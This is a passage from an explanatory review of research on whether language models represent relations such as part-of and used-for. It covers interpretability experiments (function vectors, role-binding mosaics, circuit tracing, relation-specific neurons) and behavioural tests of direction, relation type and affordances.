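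Piantadosi and Hill also explain why text might be enough to learn such roles. People can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, human concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer some of the relations between those concepts from it. They don't claim that what it learns would fully match human meaning. The octopus still lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They expect that perception and the ability to act would give models richer concepts.

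This argument removes an objection to the representation view, but it provides less positive evidence than it may seem to. Much of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite shows that the distances between a model's internal states for words or colours resemble people's similarity judgements. As Sahlgren accepted, similarity is symmetric and does not specify the type of relation. A model could therefore match people's similarity judgements perfectly without distinguishing part-of from used-for. The role of "postage stamp" depends on both the type and direction of relations, since one attaches a stamp to a letter to have the letter delivered, not the other way round.

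*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other replies to the sceptics. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models may inherit reference from the community that wrote their training text, much as a person can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it. Pavlick argues that only studies of models' internal representations can settle the question. Researchers disagree on the answer. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

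### Learning that outgrows the counts

If prediction rewards more than counting, co-occurrence should become a worse guide to what a model has learned as training continues. In transformers it did, as *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* found for the link between a thing in a scene and the spoken word for it. For each of 100 common nouns, the researchers measured the gain from a matching scene:

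gain("book") = average of log [ P("book" | a book in the scene) / P("book" | something else in the scene) ]

Co-occurrence was measured by how often a noun's scene token and spoken token appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. After the early steps of training, these counts explained less and less of the variation in gain between nouns. The same happened in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, and in transformers that received photographs instead of scene tokens, but not in LSTMs.

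The paper attributes the difference to how the networks handle earlier text. An LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary, while a transformer has attention heads, components that copy information from particular earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer transformer, about seven heads on average carried information from the scene token to the point where the model predicts the word. Switching them off raised the correct word's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it, to 4.76.

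These results show that the heads matter and that raw counts stop predicting performance well. They are weaker evidence that the model learned a general relation. The counts may have become less predictive partly because accuracy on common nouns reached a ceiling and accuracy on rarer ones caught up, which could also happen in a system that only learns associations. A model could also pass the tests by learning a hundred separate links between tokens, because the nouns tested were frequent in the training text.

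### Relations among invented names

Names that a model has never seen in a relation rule out separately learned links. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." It then asked about a relationship that it had not stated, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. The models saw no worked examples and had to answer in one word. The 14 settings fell into four families:

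| Family | Settings | Example of a stated relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Mothers and daughters; ancestors and descendants | Alice has daughter Beth |
| Ordering | Company hierarchy; age; height; speed; east and west; north and south; ahead and behind; exact age difference | Alice is older than Beth |
| Signed interactions | Genes; neurons | Gene axs represses gene bpy |
| Equivalence | Propositions; variables | I is incompatible with II |

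In most settings, models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably. They did about as well when Qin and colleagues replaced the ordinary names with random three-letter strings. (Genes and neurons already had such names.) Associations between names can't explain this, because the experimenters drew new names for every trial. The distance between two names in the prompt can't explain it either, because the answer depends on whether Beth is Alice's daughter or her mother.

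Smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B did so poorly on family trees that Qin and colleagues consider the experiments on its internal states hard to interpret. Even larger models, when told that Alice is taller than Beth and that Beth is shorter than Carol, did not reliably answer "Unknown" when asked whether Alice is taller than Carol. They made the valid inferences but did not reliably recognize an invalid one, which suggests that their grasp of ordering is imperfect even in a prompt of two short sentences.

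### Names and roles inside the model

Qin and colleagues then asked how the models represent the stated relationships. The hidden state for "Beth" might contain the tag "has mother Alice", or it might contain Beth's name together with a role, a place in the structure that any name could fill.

To find out, they ran "mosaic experiments", which combine hidden states from different prompts. They recorded the hidden states for the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a second prompt in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" and asked the model about the family relations. If Eve's states carried the tag "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice. Its answers also made Carol the daughter of Eve and still the granddaughter of Alice, so Eve seems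 to have taken over Beth's role in the whole family. When asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its answer between Beth and Eve, as one might expect with two names attached to the same role. Two further experiments made it unlikely that the "role" was merely a record of the token's position in the prompt.

The name and the role also combine in a simple way:

state(name, role) ≈ vector(name) + vector(role)

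This makes a prediction that one can test. Suppose one prompt puts Daisy at the top of a family and another puts her at the bottom. If the formula holds, subtracting one state from the other cancels her name and leaves only the change of role:

state(Daisy, bottom) − state(Daisy, top) ≈ vector(bottom) − vector(top)

Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's state and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places. This is close to the intervention that Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires, because it is designed to change the roles and leave the names alone. It also gives unusually direct evidence about the direction of the relation, since the three names and the family stay the same while the relation is reversed. The method worked less well in some of the ordering settings, perhaps because the edit left copies of the information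 unchanged in later tokens.

The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link and combined the links when asked a question. In one test, Qin and colleagues started with a prompt in which Carol was Alice's granddaughter. They wrote a second version whose first sentence made Beth Alice's mother, then copied the model's internal states from that version into the original, but only the states from the second relationship phrase to "Carol". If Carol's states had recorded her relation to Alice, the model should have stopped identifying her as Alice's granddaughter, but in most cases it still did. There were some exceptions with family trees, where the models had apparently worked out part of the longer relationship before being asked.

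In a final set of experiments, Qin and colleagues examined how the models retrieve this information. A transformer stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. The key determines when later tokens draw on the value, which is the information they receive. In Gemma-3-27B, about 200 of these keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, were enough to supply the names. Some led from a name to its role and others from a role to its name. Editing the second kind made the model name Daisy as Beth's mother, though it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. These answers contradict each other because both questions concern the same fact, so the models' "map" seems less unified than the word suggests. With yes-or-no questions, however, a similar edit changed the answers in both directions.

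Qin and colleagues conclude that the models approximate a machine that manipulates symbols, and they stress the word "approximate". For relations stated in a prompt, the larger models nearly meet the stricter criteria for representation: their internal states carry the information, work for new names and affect the answer in predictable ways.

### Function vectors

In those experiments the prompt named the relation. A model can also pick up a relation from examples, and Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that one can extract what it has picked up and use it elsewhere. For opposites, the method works as follows:

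1. Give the model many prompts that list pairs of opposites and end with a new word: hot, cold; big, small; clean, and so on. Record the output of every attention head at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Make a second set of prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the pairs no longer illustrate any relation.
3. While the model processes a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts. Measure the effect on the correct answer, then do the same for the other heads.
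4. Select the heads with the largest average effect over many tasks, and add up their average outputs for opposites. The sum is the function vector.
5. Give the model a single word without examples, add the function vector to the hidden state of the last token, and check whether the model produces the opposite.

The effect in step 3 is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of a head = P(correct answer | head replaced) − P(correct answer)

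Ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads were enough to build a function vector. Across six tasks, including naming opposites and the capitals of countries, GPT-J answered 5.5% of prompts correctly when given no examples. Adding the function vector about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only the items that the model could answer when given ten examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) credits Hendel and colleagues with discovering function vectors at the same time. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts them from single prompts instead of averaging over many.

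The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues added the vector for capitals to a sentence that began "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continued with Amsterdam instead of tulips and windmills. The vector for opposites often worked even when the prompt asked for a synonym. When the prompt said that a word "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 52.7% of the time with the vector and 2.4% without it.

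Function vectors differ from the better-known arithmetic on word vectors, in which adding a fixed offset to the vector for a country gives roughly the vector for its capital. No fixed offset can turn words into their opposites. If adding v to "hot" gives "cold", adding the same v to "cold" must give "hot":

v = cold − hot and v = hot − cold, so v = −v, so v = 0

A function vector must therefore trigger further computation in the model. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, presumably because too few layers remain for that computation.

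A sceptic could object that the vector for capitals merely makes the model answer with a capital, and that associations with the country determine which one. Kang and Choi's co-occurrence counts got many facts right this way when given a list of candidates. Todd and colleagues' data give the objection some support. The vector for capitals, decoded directly into words, yields "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They also built new vectors that matched only the 100 words most strongly associated with each original. For capitals this kept much of the effect, with 58.1% accuracy against 83.2% for the original, but for opposites accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Matching the whole vocabulary gave 29.0% for capitals and 39.6% for opposites, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation of either relation. At least for opposites, a short list of likely answers isn't enough, as one would expect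 given that almost any adjective is the opposite of something.

A more serious problem is that function vectors depend on the question's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and a word's category. They used open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In the largest Llama model they tested, the vectors grouped by question type rather than by relation.

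Opiełka and colleagues then found heads whose outputs stayed similar for the same relation whatever the format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. Hardly any of these heads were among those that make up function vectors. To compare the two kinds of vector, they gave the model prompts that mixed opposites with French translations and ended in "salty". A function vector from English questions made "sweet" much more likely. One from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket. Concept vectors from all three formats favoured "sweet", but they generally had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format and almost no effect in prompts without examples.

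These models have states that encode the relation fairly abstractly and states that strongly influence the answer, but these are mostly different states. This is a problem for the view that models represent relations, which requires the same state to do both. It doesn't refute that view, because adding a concept vector changes the output, so the later layers can use the information. We can't tell from these experiments how much they normally use it.

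### Replacing one relation with another

Function vectors add a relation to a prompt that lacks one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced a relation that a model was already using. They reported the work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers. Their method, circuit tracing, breaks a model's activity into features, which are components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and estimates how features influence each other and the output.

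They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same request in English, French and Chinese: to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small". On all three prompts they found features for "opposite" in the middle layers, features for size on the word "small", and separate features for the language. They then changed one part at a time:

- After they suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using.
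- After they exchanged the features for size with features for heat, it produced an opposite of "hot".
- After they exchanged the language features, it gave its answer in the other language.

This is roughly what one would expect if the model kept a relation separate from its terms, as a triple does. A single association between "small" and "large" has no part to replace to get "little". The researchers also note that their "opposite" and "synonym" features can be thought of as function vectors. The features worked across languages even though they came from English prompts.

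The experiment has two weaknesses. The "synonym" features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, and the main demonstration used six times. Amplifying features this much may force an outcome that they would not normally produce by themselves. Circuit tracing also can't follow the step from "opposite" to "large", because that step seems to depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method does not capture. The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies attention heads in other models, of various sizes and architectures, that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south".

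Opposites are also an easy case because opposite-of and synonym-of are both symmetric. Replacing one with the other tests whether the model distinguishes types of relation, but not whether it represents their direction. A similar experiment with part-of and has-part would be more informative.

### Relations stated in a prompt and relations learned in training

The clearest evidence for direction therefore comes from Qin and colleagues, whose experiments put every fact in the prompt. A defender of the approximation view can accept all their results and still reply that they show nothing about how a model stores "a wheel is part of a car", which it learned in training. The model can use the hidden states of every token in a prompt, whereas a fact learned in training exists only in its weights, which were adjusted gradually over a vast amount of text. Models could easily represent the two kinds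 of fact differently. Qin and colleagues themselves mention evidence that models express facts from training by tagging an entity with its attributes, an arrangement that their experiments ruled out for facts in a prompt. Similarly, in the robin experiment described earlier, models drew an inference from a sentence when it was in the prompt but not when it was in their training text.

The reply is right about individual facts but less convincing about the relations themselves. No prompt stated that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, or that "has mother" is the inverse of "has daughter". The models must have learned those rules in training, in a form general enough to apply to random strings. The function vector results also depend on facts learned in training. The examples in a prompt can show that the task is to name capitals, but the model must already have learned that Amsterdam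 is the capital of the Netherlands.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for relations in the weights more directly. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and 12 relations between named entities and their attributes, such as a company's chief executive, a person's mother and the country of a landmark. For each relation, they ranked the model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, by how well their activity distinguished questions about that relation from questions about the others. They then switched off the top 3,000, less than 0.4% of the neurons they considered in the smaller model, and tested the model on 50 facts about entities they had not used to select the neurons.

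Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test used different entities from those used to select the neurons, so the neurons can't simply have stored individual facts. Most of them were in the middle layers, as were the strongest function-vector heads. Some also affected the same relation in other languages, which suggests that those neurons weren't just responding to a phrase such as "the CEO of" in the templates Liu and colleagues used for their questions.

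However, the neurons were not neatly divided by relation. Those for fathers and mothers overlapped by about two thirds, perhaps because the same people appeared in both sets of questions. Switching off the neurons for the constellations of stars also made the models worse at naming the continents of landmarks, possibly because both involve location. In the smaller model, accuracy on mothers improved when Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons for any of five other relations. Accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one model. In every other case, the model still answered some questions correctly without the 3,000 neurons, though switching off more neurons lowered accuracy further.

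These neurons can't be removed as cleanly as Harding's test for use requires. But damaging a shared set of them impairs many unrelated pairs of entities at once, which makes it hard to argue that a model has only a separate association for each pair. However, Liu and colleagues asked for each fact in only one order, from the company to its chief executive, and Todd and colleagues likewise went from the country to its capital. A mechanism that retrieves Amsterdam from the Netherlands could pass all of these tests even if it couldn't retrieve the Netherlands from Amsterdam.

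## Errors in part-of and used-for statements

Proietti and Lenci asked models about parts and wholes in both orders to test whether the models confused the two. They also had models list the parts of objects, and compared the probabilities models gave to correct sentences and to sentences with the part and whole swapped.

### Part-of in both orders

Proietti and Lenci took their word pairs from two sources. One was a 2005 psychological study in which McRae and colleagues asked 725 people to list properties of 541 common things. Proietti and Lenci dropped the adjectives and put the part first, so "a dog has a long tail" became the pair "tail" and "dog". This produced 998 parts of 424 things. The other source was ConceptNet, whose PartOf links supplied 1,026 parts of 576 things.

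Proietti and Lenci tested GPT-4 and the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They gave each model every pair as a yes-or-no question ("Is the wheel a part of the car?") and as a true-or-false statement ("The wheel is a part of the car"). Whenever a model got one of these right, they also gave it the swapped version ("Is the car a part of the wheel?"). They credit a model with knowing that a pair is part and whole only if it gets both orders right.

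The swapped version is essential because the correct answer to every direct question was yes. A model that always answered yes would get all the direct questions right but never meet the both-orders criterion. So would a model that answered yes whenever two words were strongly associated, if every pair was strongly associated. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get half of the direct questions right and meet the criterion a quarter of the time.

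The models did very well on the direct versions, except that the chat version of Llama 2 struggled with true-or-false statements. They did much worse on the both-orders criterion. GPT-4 met it on 69% of the ConceptNet pairs when answering questions and 66% when judging statements. Proietti and Lenci describe the Llama 2 scores as around chance or far below it. All three models did better on the pairs from the psychological study, perhaps because ConceptNet's parts are more technical and less common.

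### How the two scores combine

Since a model saw the swapped version only after a correct direct answer, its final score is a product:

share of pairs that meet the criterion = D × S

D is the share of direct versions that the model gets right, and S is the share of those pairs for which it also gets the swapped version right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 direct versions right, and then 72 of the 90 corresponding swapped versions. D is 90% and S is 80%, but the model meets the criterion on only 72% of the pairs.

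Another invented model is right about 80 direct questions and 72 of the 80 swapped ones, so it also scores 72%. The model with 90 correct direct answers accepted 18 sentences like "a car is part of a wheel", while this one accepted only 8. Its other 20 failures were true sentences that it rejected, which are not errors of direction. GPT-4's 69% therefore means that it got the direction wrong for at most 31% of the pairs, though its strong direct scores suggest that swapped questions caused a good part of the shortfall.

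Errors in ConceptNet may also account for some of the shortfall, since a model is marked wrong when it rejects an incorrect link. Proietti and Lenci call the swapped sentence fairly trivial for people, but they didn't test people on the same pairs, so it is hard to say how far 69% is from a human score.

They also consider it a bad sign that the Llama 2 models did worse with statements than with questions, since the two tasks require the same knowledge. The prompt may partly explain this result for the version without chat training. That version needed five worked examples before each item, but the examples in the published prompt for statements are questions, such as "Is the sword a part of the blade?", followed by "FALSE". The chat version was given no such examples, so its difficulty with statements is better evidence that its grasp of the relation depended on the wording.

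### Parts that the models listed themselves

A model might fail on a pair only because it hasn't learned about the part. To address this, Proietti and Lenci had GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2 list the parts of each object, then tested each model on its own list. GPT-4 produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, an average of 14 each. Llama 2 produced 4,242 for 761 objects after a thorough clean-up, an average of 6. Proietti and Lenci checked about 4,000 of GPT-4's parts by hand and found that 97.5% were correct. For Llama 2 the figure was 92.9%. One rare mistake was to list famous temples, such as Luxor, as parts of a temple, which confuses parts with examples.

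Yet GPT-4 met the both-orders criterion for only 81% of the parts it had named itself when tested with questions, and 75% when tested with statements. Llama 2 failed the criterion for most of the parts it had named.

This gap is less strange than it looks, because listing parts doesn't test direction. The prompt names the whole and asks for parts, so it settles which is which before the model writes anything. Listing does test the type of the relation to some extent. "Driver" and "road" are closely associated with "car", and a model that went by association alone would list them along with "wheel" and "door". GPT-4's 97.5% is thus good evidence that it can tell parts from other associated things, at least when asked for parts, but it says nothing about whether GPT-4 would reject the swapped sentence. (Proietti and Lenci relate the gap to a more general finding that models are better at generating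 text than at judging it.)

The mistakes models make when listing an object's parts tend to be about what counts as a part. In *Large Language Models as a Tool for Mining Object Knowledge* (2024), crowdworkers gave a reason whenever they thought a part listed by a model was unlikely. Nearly half of the reasons were that the part was actually a feature of the object, and almost a third were that it wasn't essential. Others were that it was a material or that it was irrelevant. Listing a nonessential part is hardly an error, since a desk, for example, may well have a keyboard drawer.

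### Comparing sentence probabilities

A model may know something and still answer a question about it badly. Proietti and Lenci therefore also gave the two Llama 2 models plain sentences, with no instructions, and checked whether

log P("The wheel is a part of the car") > log P("The car is a part of the wheel")

Both models gave the correct sentence the higher probability for about 75% of the pairs. With random pairs, such as "zebra" and "table", they favoured each order about equally often. Proietti and Lenci note that the same models scored lower when they had to answer questions. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing would give 50% here and only 25% on the questions under the both-orders criterion.

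The probability of a sentence also depends on things that have nothing to do with parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "wheel" a probability of 0.0002 after "The" and gives "car" 0.002, because people write about cars more often. After "The wheel is a part of the", it gives "car" a probability of 0.2. After "The car is a part of the", it gives "wheel" only 0.01. If we ignore the words in between, the sentences score:

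- correct order: 0.0002 × 0.2 = 0.00004
- swapped order: 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002

The correct sentence is only twice as probable as the swapped one, even though its last word is twenty times as probable. If "wheel" were less than half as likely as it is now to begin the sentence, the swapped version would be more probable, even with the same last-word probabilities. So some of the 25% of failures may reflect which nouns tend to begin sentences. Some of the successes may too, where the part is the more common word. The random pairs don't rule this out, because neither word in them is the whole. Comparing only the last words' probabilities would instead favor the correct sentence here, since "car" is more likely than "wheel" almost anywhere.

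Unordered association still can't easily explain a score of 75%, but ordered patterns such as "wheel of the car" could. Proietti and Lenci also found only a partial trace of the relation in the models' word vectors, and they conclude that the models have a "quasi-semantic" competence.

That conclusion is about GPT-4 and Llama 2, which came out in 2023. Today's models are far more capable and can usually reason before they answer, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them. They would probably do much better, in which case the 2023 failures would reflect the limits of those models rather than the limits of what a language model can learn from text.

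### Sorting errors by type

In an error analysis, people read a model's output and sort its mistakes by kind, which a score does not show. For relations, the useful categories are a swapped direction ("a car is part of a wheel"), a wrong type of relation ("a wheel is a kind of car") and a wrong term ("a wheel is part of a spoon"). A model with only associations should often get the direction or type wrong but seldom link unrelated words. A model that represented part-of but lacked some facts should show the opposite pattern.

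Automatic scores are little help in detecting swapped terms, because many of them count the words a model's sentence shares with a reference sentence, and swapping the terms leaves nearly all of those words in place. Kasner, Konstas and Dušek (2022), in *Mind the Labels*, therefore made swapped direction a separate error category. They trained BART, a small language model, to turn triples from knowledge graphs such as DBPedia into sentences, then tested it on relations missing from the training data. Most of the triples were facts about named entities. Six versions of the model, which differed in their training or in the information they received about the relation, described the same 100 triples. Three annotators marked the errors without knowing which version wrote each sentence.

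In one triple, KET ED was the former broadcast network of the Kentucky Channel. One version of the model wrote that KET ED was broadcast on the Kentucky Channel, reversing the relation. Such errors were rare, at 2 to 8 per 100 sentences depending on the version, while annotators marked 24 to 78 sentences per version as semantically wrong. Kasner and colleagues were surprised by how few swaps they found, and suspected that few of their triples were likely to lead to one.

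Their detailed counts suggest another reason, which is that some relation names don't make the direction clear. The six versions made 28 direction errors in total, and 26 of them were on the 36 triples, out of 100, that the annotators had also flagged as unclear or as hard to word without knowing more about the entities. A relation called "godparent", for instance, doesn't indicate which of two people is the godparent of the other. These models seldom swapped the terms when the relation's name made the direction clear. The numbers are small, and the same few triples may have caused errors in several versions. The task was also easier than Proietti and Lenci's, because the model was given the fact and only had to express it.

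### Whether the answers fit together

Errors can also show up as contradictions between a model's own answers. Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, tested this for 100 everyday things, including an egg, a tree and a flashlight. For each object, three crowdworkers drew diagrams of how its parts relate, using relations such as "part of", "above", "surrounds" and "requires". Gu and colleagues turned the diagrams into 11,720 true-or-false items, such as whether an egg's yolk surrounds its shell.

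A version of GPT-3 was right 54% of the time, and Macaw, an 11-billion-parameter model built for answering questions, was right 59% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would also have scored 59%. Both models did better on part-of than on relations like "above" and "behind", which people are less likely to put into writing.

To measure coherence, Gu and colleagues asked the models about every relation between every two parts and counted how often the answers broke a simple rule:

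violation rate = times the rule was broken / times the rule applied

One rule, asymmetry, required a model that accepts "the trunk is above the roots" to reject "the roots are above the trunk". Another required it to accept the inverse, "the roots are below the trunk". Both rules cover the same twelve directed relations, so one can compare how often the models accepted the contradiction with how often they accepted the correct restatement.

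| | GPT-3 | Macaw |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a statement overall | 13% | 58% |
| After accepting "x above y", also accepted "y above x" | 23% | 65% |
| After accepting "x above y", also accepted "y below x" | 29% | 66% |

In the rows with x and y, "above" is an example, and the figures are averages over all twelve relations. A model that represented direction would accept the contradiction about 0% of the time and the restatement about 100% of the time. Both models accepted the contradiction almost as readily as the restatement. This is the expected result if a model represents that two parts are related but not the direction of the relation. The crowdworkers contradicted each other on only 80 of the 11,720 items. In one of these, one crowdworker treated a guitar's neck as part of the fingerboard and another treated the fingerboard as part of the neck.

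Gu and colleagues passed the models' answers to a program that searched for the set of answers that best matched the model's confidence in each one without breaking any rule. This raised accuracy to 70% for GPT-3 and 79% for Macaw. The program contained the rules but no facts about eggs or trees, so the extra accuracy had to come from information already in the models' probabilities. Both models are even older than GPT-4, and their contradictions are mainly of historical interest.

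### Used-for as one relation among several

There is less evidence on used-for than on part-of. None of the studies described here tests models on a large set of used-for sentences in both orders, as Proietti and Lenci did for part-of. One reason may be that the test works less well for used-for. Swapping the terms of "a car is used for driving" gives "driving is used for a car", which sounds wrong because an activity and an object have changed places. A model could reject it without representing what cars are for. It is more informative to test whether a model can distinguish used-for from other relations and whether its performance depends on familiar pairs.

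Models have long been able to connect objects with their functions. Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, gave BERT and its successor RoBERTa sentences that listed up to ten properties of a thing but left out its name. The models guessed the thing about as well from functional properties as from encyclopaedic ones, such as where it is found, and better than from perceptual ones, which describe how it looks. But the functional properties included what animals do, such as eating fish, and the perceptual properties were less distinctive, applying on average to about twice as many things. A model could also succeed by association, because the task doesn't test whether it knows how the thing and the property are related.

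In *Navigating Semantic Relations*, Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, pairs of terms from ConceptNet and had it rank the possible relations between them. UsedFor and PartOf were among the five relations it ranked most accurately. Across all relations, however, its top choice was wrong for most pairs. In a harder version, they gave the model examples of each relation instead of its name and definition. Its agreement with ConceptNet, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was then 0.09 when it chose from all the relations and 0.39 when it chose from five. In many of its mistakes, it chose kind-of. The study did not test whether the model could detect when the two terms were swapped.

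Compound nouns provide another test, because they leave the relation unstated. A research group is a group intended for research, while a car door is part of a car. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, wrote nine paraphrases for each of 668 familiar compounds, one per relation, and checked which paraphrase a model gave the highest probability. Versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 billion parameters picked the correct one for 38% to 45% of the compounds. Random guessing would score 11%, but 270 of the compounds express a purpose, so a model that always chose "intended for" would score 40%. The models did not follow this pattern, and purpose was one of the relations they most often got wrong.

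Rambelli and colleagues made 64 new compounds by replacing one noun with a broader term, and had the models choose a paraphrase from a list. With these, Mistral tended to overuse purpose instead of missing it, choosing it even where the answer key had something else. It described a "glove container", derived from "glove box", as a container intended for gloves, while the key's paraphrase was that it contains gloves. Most people would accept both. The reversal may also have come from the change of method, since a sentence's probability depends on its wording and "intended for" is a rather stiff phrase.

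They also found that Mistral's accuracy in choosing paraphrases for the familiar compounds varied with the direction of the relation. It chose correctly for 96% of the compounds in which the main noun produces the other thing, as a food company produces food, but for only 15% of those in which the roles are reversed, like "bank loan", which the answer key paraphrased as a loan that a bank produces. There were only 13 reversed compounds, and the paraphrase is awkward, so this is at most weak evidence about how Mistral handles direction.

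### Uses that association does not predict

A model that has stored only "towel, used for, drying" can't determine whether a shirt could be used instead. Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible its affordances. These go beyond the usual uses that ConceptNet records, so tests of affordances show whether a model's knowledge of uses extends past familiar pairs.

Such tests can also hold association constant. In one of 18 short scenarios that Glenberg and Robertson published in 2000, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. They chose the objects so that, according to a statistical model of word use, "shirt" and "glasses" were equally unrelated to the rest of the story. Only knowledge of what shirts and glasses can do should separate them. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account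 for Affordances*, ran the scenarios on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. Only GPT-3 gave the glasses a significantly lower probability than the shirt. Its probabilities for the shirt and the towel did not differ significantly, which suggests that it wasn't relying only on association. But GPT-3's probabilities accounted for only about a third of the object's effect on how sensible 123 people rated the sentences.

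Later models closed much of this gap. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool is missing and association points to the wrong substitute. For example, a saucepan is better than a screwdriver for hammering in a nail. Each problem offered one suitable but unrelated object, two associated but useless ones and an irrelevant one. People chose correctly about 86% of the time. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower when it had to answer at once, but reached 85% when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing. GPT-3.5 scored far lower. People and models all did worse with five more objects to choose from, though GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained well above chance.

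This is probably the best evidence that models can go beyond stored pairs of objects and uses. If GPT-4o had chosen by association, it would have kept picking the decoys. The improvement from step-by-step prompting is also a reason for caution about Proietti and Lenci's scores, because the models they tested had to answer in one word. Still, 20 problems are few, and Gjerde and colleagues say that finding out how the models solve them would require looking inside the models.

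The most recent test, *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is a game of twenty questions built partly from UsedFor links. The model is given eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through", and has to find the one that a hidden object has. It may ask only about physical properties such as material and shape. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 15 models, winning 45.9% of the games, while five people averaged 64.2% on a subset. When the models were given the object's name and had only to choose from the eight options, they scored between 54.6% and 75.6%.

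Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, because a model that knows the object is a knife can look up what knives do. Recall is probably part of the explanation, but the game also requires good questions. The models' questions became almost useless after about the fifth turn, and even a program that always asked the question expected to narrow the options most won only 51.2% of the games. A low score may therefore reflect poor questioning as much as poor knowledge of uses.

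Jiang and colleagues gave four of the models transcripts of games they had solved and asked them to name the hidden object. The models failed in about nine out of ten cases. In those games, at least, they had apparently worked out what the object could do from its shape and material, without first identifying it and recalling its use.

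## Telling one relation from another in both orders

Proietti and Lenci asked about a single relation, so a model could do well on their test without distinguishing part-of from kind-of. In a harder test, the model chooses among several relations for each pair, presented in both orders. To pass, it has to get both the type of relation and its direction right.

### People and models on six relations

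*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people on six lexical relations between nouns: opposites, synonyms, kind-of, part-of, and the inverses of the last two. Each item was an unfinished sentence, such as "a wall is a part of a". Forty-eight people completed 10,507 of these sentences, with four people answering each sentence and each person giving up to five nouns. The models were two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3, and their answers were the words they gave the highest probability. The answer key came mostly from WordNet.

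Cao and colleagues used five measures:

- Soundness is how often the top answer is correct.
- Completeness is the share of all the correct answers that a model or group of people gives.
- Symmetry, which they measured only for opposites and synonyms, is how often each word of a pair brings up the other. If "day" brings up "night", then "night" should bring up "day".
- Prototypicality is how closely a model's answers match the ones people give most often. For "a wall is a part of a", the favourite was "building".
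- Distinguishability is how far a model ranks words that stand in the requested relation ahead of words that stand in a different one.

None of these measures asymmetry. A model that completes "a wall is a part of a" with "building" might also complete "a building is a part of a" with "wall", and no score checks for both at once. Distinguishability comes closest, because it treats kind-of and its inverse as separate relations. For a requested relation r and another relation s, it is

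D(r, s) = max(average rank of s-words − average rank of r-words, 0)

with ranks scaled to run from 0 at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. In the wall example, a model scores higher if it puts "building" and "house" ahead of "partition", which is a broader term for a wall and not a whole that contains one. Six relations make 30 ordered pairs, and the overall score is the area under a curve that counts how many pairs exceed each possible threshold. That area equals the sum of the 30 individual scores.

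| Measure | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness, opposites | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Soundness, other relations | 0.54 to 0.75 | mostly around 0.30 |
| Completeness, other relations | 0.38 to 0.50 | below 0.25 |
| Symmetry, opposites | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Symmetry, synonyms | 0.65 | 0.34 |
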